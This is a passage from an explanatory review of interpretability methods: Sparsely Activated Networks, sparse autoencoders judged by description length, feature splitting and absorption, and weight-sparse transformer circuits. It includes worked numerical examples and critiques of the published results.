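| Identity | −44.3 to +9.1 | −0.8 to −0.1 | −1.7 to +2.0 |
| ReLU | −44.3 to +6.5 | −1.6 to 0.0 | −71.5 to +2.2 |
| Top-k absolutes | −13.5 to −0.4 | −8.8 to −0.3 | −19.6 to −0.5 |
| Extrema-Pool | −9.3 to +1.8 | −1.7 to +1.3 | −5.0 to −0.6 |
| Extrema | −2.0 to +3.0 | −11.4 to −7.3 | −13.7 to −4.0 |

With kernels three pixels wide, Extrema-Pool compressed MNIST digits to 30% of their original size, by the paper's count, and the classifier lost no accuracy from the 92.07% it reached on the original images. Extrema compressed the digits further, to between 5% and 9% of their original size, but accuracy fell by at least seven percentage points.

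The most convincing result is a comparison between top-k and Extrema-Pool on the epilepsy data. The two functions had the same CR⁻¹ at every kernel length, so they differed only in where they put their spikes. Top-k had errors of 0.73 to 0.78, and Extrema-Pool had errors of 0.41 to 0.46. Spreading the spikes out reduced the error by about two-fifths. The effect on image accuracy was similar. With the largest kernels on Fashion-MNIST, the descriptions were about equally short, but accuracy fell by 19.6 points with top-k and 4.3 points with Extrema-Pool.

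### Accuracy gains that are probably noise

Bizopoulos and Koutsouris highlight the Extrema network with 12-sample kernels on the epilepsy data. Its description was 34% the size of the original, and the classifier's accuracy rose 3.0 points from 82.10%. They take the epilepsy results as a sign that the networks pick out the most important features.

But the identity function, which selects nothing, gained 6.6 points with kernels of the same length. Its reconstruction was an almost perfect copy of the original, with an error of 0.02, so the gain can't have come from discarding unimportant features. It may have come from a change in the scale of the signal, or from luck in training the classifier.

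Luck evidently plays a large part in these results. With 11-sample kernels, the identity function again copied the signal almost perfectly, yet accuracy fell by 44.3 points to 37.8%, about what a classifier would score by always choosing one of the two larger classes. Exactly the same drop occurs twice with ReLU, which suggests that training sometimes failed completely. The median change over the eight kernel lengths, which is less sensitive to such failures, was +5.9 points for the identity function and +0.9 for Extrema.

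Bizopoulos's thesis includes another run on the same data, with kernels of 15 to 22 samples. In that run, Extrema scored between 67.2% and 80.7%, below the 82.14% for the original data at every kernel length. The networks may well preserve most of the information the classifier needs, but the claim that they improve on the original signal has little support.

### What φ leaves out

The paper's abstract calls description length "a direct and unbiased measure" of a model's complexity. That claim is too strong even for MDL, given Grünwald's warning about the choice of code, and φ differs from MDL in several ways.

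φ counts the numbers in a description, not the bits needed to store them. Suppose each sample in the Apnea-ECG signal takes 16 bits, each weight and spike height takes 32, and each position takes 10, enough to distinguish 1,024 places. The description then takes 72 × 32 + 14 × 42 = 2,892 bits, or 18% of the original 16,000, whereas φ gives 10%. If 8 bits were enough for each weight and height, the description would take 5%. Hinton and van Camp used noisy weights to find out how much precision a network needs, but φ doesn't account for precision. Ayonrinde and colleagues do include the precision of each activation when they apply MDL to sparse autoencoders.

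φ also charges the full cost of the weights to every input. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the kernel once and then uses it for the whole dataset. The kernel accounts for 72 of the roughly 100 numbers in the Apnea-ECG description. If the four test pieces shared that cost, CR⁻¹ would fall from 0.10 to (72 + 4 × 28) / 4,000 = 0.046, and with more data it would approach 0.028. By charging for the kernel each time, φ discourages long kernels more than MDL would.

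For images, however, the published figures seem to count too few weights. Two kernels of 6 × 6 pixels have 72 weights. Top-k keeps 32 spikes, which count as three numbers each, so CR⁻¹ should be (72 + 96) / 784 = 0.21. The paper gives 0.14, which fits a count of 6 weights per kernel instead of 36. The same pattern holds for the other kernel sizes. The image descriptions are therefore somewhat longer than the paper reports, though the difference is small for small kernels.

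The way φ combines length and error is also arbitrary. In MDL both are measured in bits, because the sender also transmits corrections for whatever the model gets wrong. φ instead penalizes a description the length of the original as much as having no reconstruction. Since it squares both terms, the larger one dominates. For Apnea-ECG, most of φ comes from the error, so halving the description length would lower φ by only about 0.01.

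The most serious consequence appears on Fashion-MNIST, where the ReLU network with kernels four pixels wide collapsed. It had practically no active units and reconstructed nothing, and the classifier lost 71.5 points. Its description was almost empty, so CR⁻¹ was 0.01, while L̃ and φ were both 1.00. The identity network with the same kernel size had an error of 0.06 and lost 0.1 points, but its φ was 4.22. By φ, the network that outputs nothing is much better. It also has the lowest φ of all the ReLU networks on this dataset, so anyone who used φ to choose among them would pick it.

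Hinton and van Camp faced an earlier form of this problem. A network with no spikes always has a φ close to 1, so any network with a higher φ ranks below an empty one. That includes every identity network in the experiments, six of the 15 ReLU networks on Physionet, and even a useful Extrema-Pool network on Fashion-MNIST, which had a φ of 1.16 and lost only 0.6 points. Most networks with Extrema or Extrema-Pool score well below 1, so φ can still help to compare them with each other. A simple safeguard would be to set a maximum acceptable error before looking for the shortest description.

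### Kernels judged by eye

The evidence that the networks are interpretable consists of pictures of the kernels. Bizopoulos and Koutsouris say one can confirm "by visual inspection" that the Extrema and Extrema-Pool kernels match recurring patterns in the signals, such as a single heartbeat. They call the kernels of the identity and ReLU networks noisy. They didn't ask cardiologists or anyone else to identify the kernels, or test whether people could use the kernels to predict what the network would do.

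The comparison is also uneven because some of the kernels have only one weight, and a single weight has no shape that could be clear or noisy. The identity network selected using φ had such a kernel on all 15 signals, and the ReLU network had one on four of them. Those four ReLU networks do little more than copy the positive or negative half of the signal, which explains why their errors are about 0.5.

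Still, the networks make a repetitive signal easy to describe. Someone who has the Apnea-ECG kernel and a list of 14 positions and heights can draw the reconstruction by hand, which meets Lipton's standard of simulatability. Each spike also has the same meaning wherever it occurs, which is that the pattern appears at that position and height. It is harder to work out why a spike is missing, because Extrema may have removed it for being close to a larger one.

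Such a description works because one pattern accounts for much of the signal. Bizopoulos and Koutsouris acknowledge that their kernels can change only in height, and that this isn't enough for more complex data. Without another kernel, the model fits a longer heartbeat poorly. They suggest letting kernels stretch as well, if the improvement in φ justifies the extra numbers. These experiments don't show whether anything similar would work on language models, which have far more than one or two features.

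Another limitation is that, in the classification experiments, a separate and less readable network makes the decision. With 12-sample kernels, the Sparsely Activated Network for the epilepsy data has 24 weights. Its output goes to an ordinary convolutional network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, which has about 90,000 parameters based on the layer sizes in the paper. A doctor could see which spikes make up the reconstructed signal, but would have to look inside the classifier to find out why it labelled the recording as epilepsy.

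## Sparse autoencoders and how description length sets their size

A Sparsely Activated Network describes a heartbeat as a few scaled copies of one pattern. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a language model's activations in a similar way, but with thousands or millions of patterns, each a direction in activation space. Researchers add it after the model is trained to try to separate features that share neurons because of superposition.

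The researcher has to choose how many latents the SAE has and how many may be active at once. Shi and colleagues point out that the number of latents is a setting, not an estimate of how many features the model contains. One way to choose this number is to use description length.

### From activations to latents and back

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the following design at OpenAI:

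1. Take the activations x of one layer for one token, and subtract a learned offset b.
2. Multiply the result by a table of weights, the encoder, to get a score for each latent. There are usually many more latents than activations.
3. Keep the k highest scores and set the others to zero. The result, z, is the sparse description of x.
4. Multiply each active latent by its own direction, add up the results, and add b back. The directions together form the decoder, or dictionary.
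5. Measure the squared distance between this reconstruction and x. Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and offset to reduce it.

In symbols, with x̂ for the reconstruction:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b, loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose a layer has only two activations, (1.3, 1.5), and the SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the offset be zero and the encoder use the same directions. The scores are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. With k = 1, only the last latent stays active, and the reconstruction is 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.19, 1.58). The squared error is 0.02, compared with 3.94 for a reconstruction of all zeros.

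Earlier SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that top-k gave lower reconstruction error at the same L0. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps the highest scores across a batch of inputs, so more complex inputs can use more latents.

An SAE adds a lot of parameters. One with 25,000 latents, covering only one layer of GPT-2 small, has about 38 million weights in its encoder and decoder, nearly a third as many as the whole model. Researchers hope that each latent will be so much easier to describe than a neuron that the extra parameters are worth it.

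### What larger models require

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models ending with GPT-4. The largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. With k held at 32, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

Larger SAEs also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as many tokens. If the compute per token grows in proportion to n, total training compute rises about 45-fold.

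Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of the GPT-4 SAEs, measured as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activations. With k = 32, the formula gives 0.36 for a million latents, 0.30 for 16 million, and never less than 0.20. That lower limit can't hold indefinitely, because an unlimited dictionary could contain every possible activation list, but it suggests that adding latents has diminishing returns at practical sizes.

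Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in some of these SAEs also went dead, meaning they stopped activating. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

The reconstruction still lost much of what GPT-4 uses. When it replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. On a more common measure, the same SAE did very well, avoiding 98.2% of the damage caused by replacing the activations with zeros. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They also report that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning, though they thought better methods and larger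 SAEs might fix this.

### Why the sparsest description is not the shortest

An SAE with one active latent per token would be as sparse as possible. It could also be perfectly accurate if it were wide enough to have a separate latent for every activation list it might encounter. Gao and colleagues call such an SAE "completely structure-less", because it would be a lookup table that shows nothing about what different inputs have in common.

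Ayonrinde and colleagues use minimum description length to rule this out. They imagine sending a model's activations to someone who has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to say which one it is and how strong it is. The number of bits per token is at most about

DL ≈ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for one strength and D is the number of latents in the dictionary. A wider dictionary usually allows a lower L0, but it takes more bits to pick out each latent.

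The paper compares three ways of sending the activations of GPT-2 small, with B = 7:

| Description | L0 | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last figure differs from the paper's, which is 13,993. The paper multiplies the 1,999 bits needed to choose one of 50,257¹²⁸ latents by the 7 bits for the strength, although its formula adds them. Adding them still leaves the SAE's description the shortest, but the lookup table's is only 1.4 times as long, instead of ten times. With a gap this small, it matters more that the SAE accounts for only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact.

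The better reason to reject the lookup table is the size of its dictionary, which the formula leaves out. The dictionary would have more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries, too many to send or store. The SAE's dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so after about 39,000 tokens it has saved more bits than its dictionary takes up.

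Under this formula, doubling an SAE's dictionary adds one bit to the description for each active latent. For the GPT-2 SAE, doubling shortens the description only if the wider dictionary reaches the same error with at most 62 active latents instead of 65.

### Strokes, dots and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues choose an SAE by first fixing the largest acceptable error. They then train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet this limit, find how coarsely they can round the activations, and pick the SAE with the shortest description. Fixing the error first avoids the problem with φ, which could rank an empty network above a useful one.

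They tried this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using the images themselves and not the activations of another network. All the SAEs had about the same error, but their latents looked very different:

- In narrow SAEs with many active latents, the latents were dots or small fragments that could belong to almost any digit.
- In very wide SAEs with few active latents, they looked like whole digits copied from the dataset.
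- In the SAE with the shortest description, they looked like pen strokes, which several digits can share.

Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, and the method found them without being set up to do so. But the researchers judged the latents by eye, on a dataset where people already know what the parts should be, and language models are harder to check this way.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity, so that a reader can understand each latent separately. An ordinary SAE decoder has this property in one sense, because each active latent adds its own direction to the reconstruction regardless of which others are active. A decoder with added non-linear layers might need fewer bits, but the effect of one latent could then depend on all the others. Independent additivity concerns only how latents combine, so it doesn't guarantee that each latent has a clear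 meaning.

Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 but preserve different information. An SAE chosen by description length at a fixed squared error could therefore still leave out information a researcher needs. In experiments on GPT-2 small, Deshpande also trained the SAE to make linear predictors fitted to its reconstruction give the same answers as those fitted to the original activations. This reduced the disagreement between the two sets of predictors by about 11% without increasing the reconstruction error, but it did not produce cleaner concepts in a test on a Pythia model.

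### When splitting a feature saves bits

Wider SAEs often replace one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Splitting is sometimes useful, as in Barez and colleagues' example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. In other cases it produces dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts, which do little to help people understand the model.

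Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a simple case with two features, A and B, each either present or absent. An SAE can use one latent for each feature and activate both when the features coincide, or it can use three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, with at most one active at a time. Both designs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

If a latent is active with probability p, sending whether it is active takes on average

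H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs:

| A and B coincide on | Latents | L0 | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | A; B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | A alone; B alone; both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% of inputs | A; B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% of inputs | A alone; B alone; both | 0.11 | 0.598 |

L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, so training for sparsity alone would always split the features. With these probabilities, splitting reduces description length only if the features occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

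This happens because the formula counts the bits for each latent separately. Encoding all the latents together would take the same number of bits in both designs, because both convey the same facts about A and B. This minimum is 0.938 bits when the features are independent, and two latents encoded separately reach it. When the features coincide on 9% of inputs, the minimum is 0.595 bits, and three latents encoded separately come very close. The criterion therefore selects the latents that need the fewest extra bits when encoded one at a time, and people also try to understand latents one at a time.

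#### Features that contain other features

Description length is less helpful when one feature always implies another. Every bird is an animal, for instance. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird:

| Design | L0 | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Animal" and "bird", sent separately | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| "Bird" and "animal other than a bird", sent separately | 0.50 | 1.62 |
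| "Animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.75 | 1.50 |

In an ordinary SAE, which treats its latents separately, a latent for all animals except birds gives a lower L0 and a shorter description than one for all animals, though most people would find the latter more natural. The natural latents give the shortest description only if the SAE's design includes the hierarchy, so that the sender doesn't have to specify whether there is a bird when there is no animal. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggest arranging latents in trees, where a latent can be active only if its parent is.

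### Blocks of directions

A feature may also vary in ways that a single direction can't express. Curves in an image can have any orientation, so their representation may form a loop in activation space. An ordinary SAE has to cover the loop with many latents, each for a narrow range of orientations.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions that become active together. In the vision network InceptionV1, one block covered curves of every orientation, whereas individual neurons and SAE latents had each covered a small range. If this is right, some feature splitting comes from the design of SAEs and reveals little about the network.

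The team, which includes two of the researchers behind the description-length method, compared blocks with ordinary latents using a fuller version of that method. It adds up the bits needed to encode which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. To decide how much error to allow, they degraded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 until its performance suffered. Classification was almost unaffected as long as the activations kept about 80% of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90%.

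Blocks save bits mainly because one label identifies several directions. Specifying which 32 of 32,768 latents are active takes about 362 bits, while specifying which 8 of 8,192 four-direction blocks are active takes about 89. Larger blocks need more bits to record the numbers inside them, which limits the savings. For DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions and beat ordinary SAEs at every width and sparsity that Fel and colleagues tested. Blocks with room for 16 directions used only about three on average.

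A reader then has to understand a small space of possibilities for each feature instead of a single strength. Counting bits can't determine whether people find one curve block easier to use than a dozen curve latents.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Researchers usually judge latents, like neurons, by having a language model describe them and then scoring the descriptions. SAE latents often score well. If high scores showed that an SAE had found what a model learned, the scores should drop for a model that has learned nothing.

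In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on copies with randomized weights. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that it had no consistent input. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 latents from each SAE and then to judge, from the descriptions, which tokens activated them.

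The control scored close to chance, but trained and random models often had similar scores, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the scores overlapped. The gap was larger in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Scores rose with model size for the random models as well as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because their SAEs for larger models had more latents, each with a more specific role. Better scores for larger models' latents are therefore poor evidence that the models themselves are easier to interpret.

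An SAE can score highly on a random network because the network still gives the same word similar activations each time, which lets the SAE find a latent for that word. One latent from an untrained model responded to "trainers" in texts about both coaches and shoes. This latent is easy to describe, but it only reflects the input.

Heap and colleagues could tell the trained and random models apart with a different measure, which was how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in random models but increased in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. Some latents in the trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs do find learned features in trained models, and that average scores don't show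 the difference. They also cite an experiment on chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

### Random latents in trained models

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

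When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. An ordinary top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two-thirds of the variance. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The choice of activation function can greatly affect how many it finds.

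On real activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three handicapped versions. One had a random decoder that training could not change, and another had a random encoder. In the last, training could adjust each decoder direction, but only within about 37° of its random starting point. These baselines came close to the full SAEs:

| Test | Full SAE | Baseline |
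| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The paper concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, but this depends on the baseline. The limit of 37° leaves a lot of room for learning, because two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of a Gemma 2 2B layer's activations are nearly always close to 90° apart. A direction that has moved by 37° gets more than a third of its squared length from training.

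With completely random directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, but detecting a concept from a single latent was just as accurate as with a full SAE in one comparison, at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. So the detection test hardly distinguishes learned directions from random ones, while the reconstruction and editing tests do so to some extent.

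Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They propose using the random versions of SAEs as a standard check. A new design would have to clearly outperform them before researchers credit it with finding real features.

### Latents that miss their own concept

A latent can also have a convincing description but fail to respond to some inputs that fit it. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that responds to most such words but not to "short", which has its own latent that includes part of the "starts with S" direction. Researchers call this feature absorption. As with the latent for animals other than birds, the SAE uses one fewer active latent by leaving the general one off.

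Absorption makes latents unreliable as detectors. For example, someone who uses a latent to watch for dangerous content could miss the cases that are common enough to have their own latent. The usual scoring methods can fail to detect this because they mostly check whether the latent's description fits the inputs that activate it.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used first letters to look for the problem, because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. They studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, and sparser ones also had more splitting. For instance, using two latents instead of one made words starting with L much easier to detect, which suggests that the L feature had split, but it made little difference for N.

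This is a problem for the idea that larger language models simply need larger SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that adding latents reduces the error and generally improves their measures of quality, but none of those measures tests specifically for absorption.

A wrong L0 can do more than split features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that it makes SAEs learn incorrect ones. The two features from the splitting example can show how this might happen. Suppose A and B have directions at right angles and coincide on 9% of inputs, and each occurs alone on 1%. The SAE has two latents but may activate only one at a time:

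- With one latent for A and one for B, it misses one of the features whenever they coincide. Its average squared error is 0.09.
- With one latent for A and one for the mixture A + B, it makes a mistake only when B occurs alone. Its average squared error is 0.005.

Training would therefore favour the mixture, although the model has no such feature. If the SAE could activate two latents at once, separate latents for A and B would have no error. Description length might help avoid this mistake, since it doesn't reward a low L0 for its own sake. However, nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model.

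### Finding features and using them

Korznikov and colleagues also cite two sets of results from 2025, one from Google DeepMind, in which SAEs underperformed on practical tasks. These failures matter because people want interpretability methods for tasks like detecting harmful behaviour, and readable descriptions alone aren't enough reason to use a method.

One reply is that these tasks don't need an SAE. Barez and colleagues recommend linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. A probe can use everything in the activations, while an SAE discards part of them and is trained without labels. On this view, SAEs are for exploring a model whose features aren't known in advance.

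The results of exploration depend partly on chance. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data with a different random start, often fewer than half of the latents reappear. Common, clear latents tend to reappear more often than rare, specific ones, which researchers would also be least likely to think of testing with a probe.

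## Sparse weights and parameter decomposition

Even if an SAE found the same clear latents every time, they would only describe what a layer represents. To explain how a model gets from one representation to the next, someone still has to read the weights. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, so knowing that a neuron responds to surnames doesn't explain how it detects them or how its output affects the rest of the model. Circuits made of SAE latents can also have many connections to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that needed thousands of latents and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour.

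There are two main ways to make the weights themselves easier to read. One is to train a model in which nearly all the weights are zero. The other is to split the weights of an ordinary trained model into simpler parts.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

Leo Gao and a team at OpenAI took the first approach. They trained transformers on Python code, mostly with eight layers and a width of 2,048. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each table and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. Weights set to zero still received gradients, so a later step could make them large enough to be kept again.

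In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. A neuron in a model of this width has 4,096 possible connections, so on average about four of them were non-zero.

Gao and colleagues also made the activations mildly sparse by keeping only the quarter with the largest absolute values at various points in the network. This helped, but making activations much sparser worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability. Sparser weights also concentrated the activations in fewer coordinates, without any extra pressure toward sparse activations.

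### Finding and measuring circuits

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with a single or double quote. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit is made of nodes, which are neurons or other single coordinates of the network, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them.

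Each node gets an on-off switch. The search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × number of nodes switched on

where λ is the price of a node. A node that is off keeps its average activation from the training data, whatever the input, so it carries no information about the task. The search aimed for a loss of 0.15, which is what a model would get by always giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

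Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges on average. When the researchers switched off only the circuits' nodes in the sparse model, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

Some of the difference may come from counting edges. The search removes nodes, so in a dense model the count includes nearly every weight between the remaining nodes, even those that hardly matter. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It reports that pruning 70% or 90% of the weights in trained image classifiers left circuits with about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, respectively, roughly what one would expect from deleting weights at random. But the circuits made up at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before and had at least as many nodes. Removing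 weights after training therefore doesn't seem to simplify a network's computation. Training with sparse weights from the start might, but counting nodes would be a useful check on the 16-fold figure.

### How a model closes a quotation

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works like this:

1. The first feedforward block reads the token that opens the string and computes two signals. A "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of quote. A "quote type classifier" is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
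2. An attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, looks for the token where the detector is active. It copies the classifier's value from there to the end of the string.
3. The sign of that value determines which quote the model outputs.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges in total, 32 of which are not used in the task. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning across all the training data.

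Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, including this one, spending about a day on each. They chose all three for their apparent simplicity, but the other two were messier. One of those determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and they think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

The bracket circuit is the best evidence that the researchers understood what they had found. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. For example, a nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, while a flat list of the same length with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the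 circuit should mistake it for a flat list.

The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list also made the sparse model close two brackets. The explanation therefore correctly predicted the model's behavior on new kinds of input, which the size of a circuit can't show.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

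A small circuit can do a task without showing how the full model does it. The search accepts any set of nodes that gives the right answers while the other nodes are held at their average values, and that set might work differently when the others vary. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but also presents evidence that the circuits don't match the models' "true computations". Gao and colleagues agree that their test of faithfulness is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

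This criticism weakens the 16-fold result, because a small circuit is only useful if it explains the model it came from. It matters less for the bracket circuit, where the predictions held for the complete model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask, without choosing a task, whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters anywhere in the training text. For each weight, they set it to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions.

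They then remove the weight everywhere and put it back only at the tokens a rule picks out. The share of the lost performance that returns is the rule's recovery. Putting the weight back only at all the other tokens gives the inverse, which should be low. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

and a weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens. One weight in a model from Gao and colleagues matters at the words "import" and "from". Its rule has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, so it gets a perfect score.

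The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

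Drori's two models allow the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of reliably explained weights is about six times higher in the sparse model. The dense model's rates fall much further on new text, which suggests that many of its rules fitted chance patterns in the first sample.

The dense model may still contain more explained weights in total. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, so it has about 20,000 non-zero weights for every million weights in the dense model. At the rates above, about 1,900 of those 20,000 have a reliable rule, compared with 15,000 of the dense model's million. The advantage of sparsity is that it leaves far fewer weights unexplained, about 18,000 instead of 985,000.

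A single weight can also be more specific than the neuron it belongs to. For example, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and the rules for these weights distinguish between one-, two- and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

Still, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider the share with a reliable rule a lower bound, because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't express a condition such as "inside an open string". The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

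### Which number of parameters matters

Gao and colleagues tested how circuit size varies with a model's size and number of non-zero weights. When they kept the total number of parameters fixed, fewer non-zero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. When they fixed the number of non-zero weights and made the model wider, the circuits got smaller and the predictions got better.

The first result is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The second contradicts the claim that more parameters make a network harder to interpret, at least if smaller circuits are easier to interpret. It is consistent with the narrower claim that more non-zero parameters make a network harder to interpret.

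Description length shows why the two counts differ so much. Gao and colleagues note that specifying which weights are non-zero takes roughly L0 × log N bits, where L0 is the number of non-zero weights and N is the total. Suppose each non-zero weight also takes 16 bits for its value:

| Total weights | Non-zero weights | Bits for positions | Bits for values | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
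| 10 million | 1 million | 23 million | 16 million | 39 million |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 30 million | 16 million | 46 million |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | none | 16 billion | 16 billion |

A hundred times as many weights make the description only about 17% longer if nearly all of them are zero. If they were all non-zero, the description would be about 350 times longer than that.

But description length doesn't fully explain circuit size, because a wider model takes slightly more bits to describe but has smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider model with the same L0 has fewer non-zero weights per neuron. That seems a more likely reason for the smaller circuits, and it agrees with the experiment by Kong and others in which splitting neurons reduced polysemanticity.

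### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and don't expect them to match the best dense models in ability. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes a similar model with 416 million parameters, but at most 90% of them are zero, which leaves roughly 42 million or more that are non-zero.

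One way around this problem is to use a small sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, adding layers called bridges that translate activations between them. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other type of quote. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

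Dense models may also be easier to trace than this work assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary feedforward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do, and used those neurons to trace circuits. This makes sparse training less necessary for finding circuits, though each neuron in a dense model's circuit still has all its connections.

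### Splitting trained weights into parts

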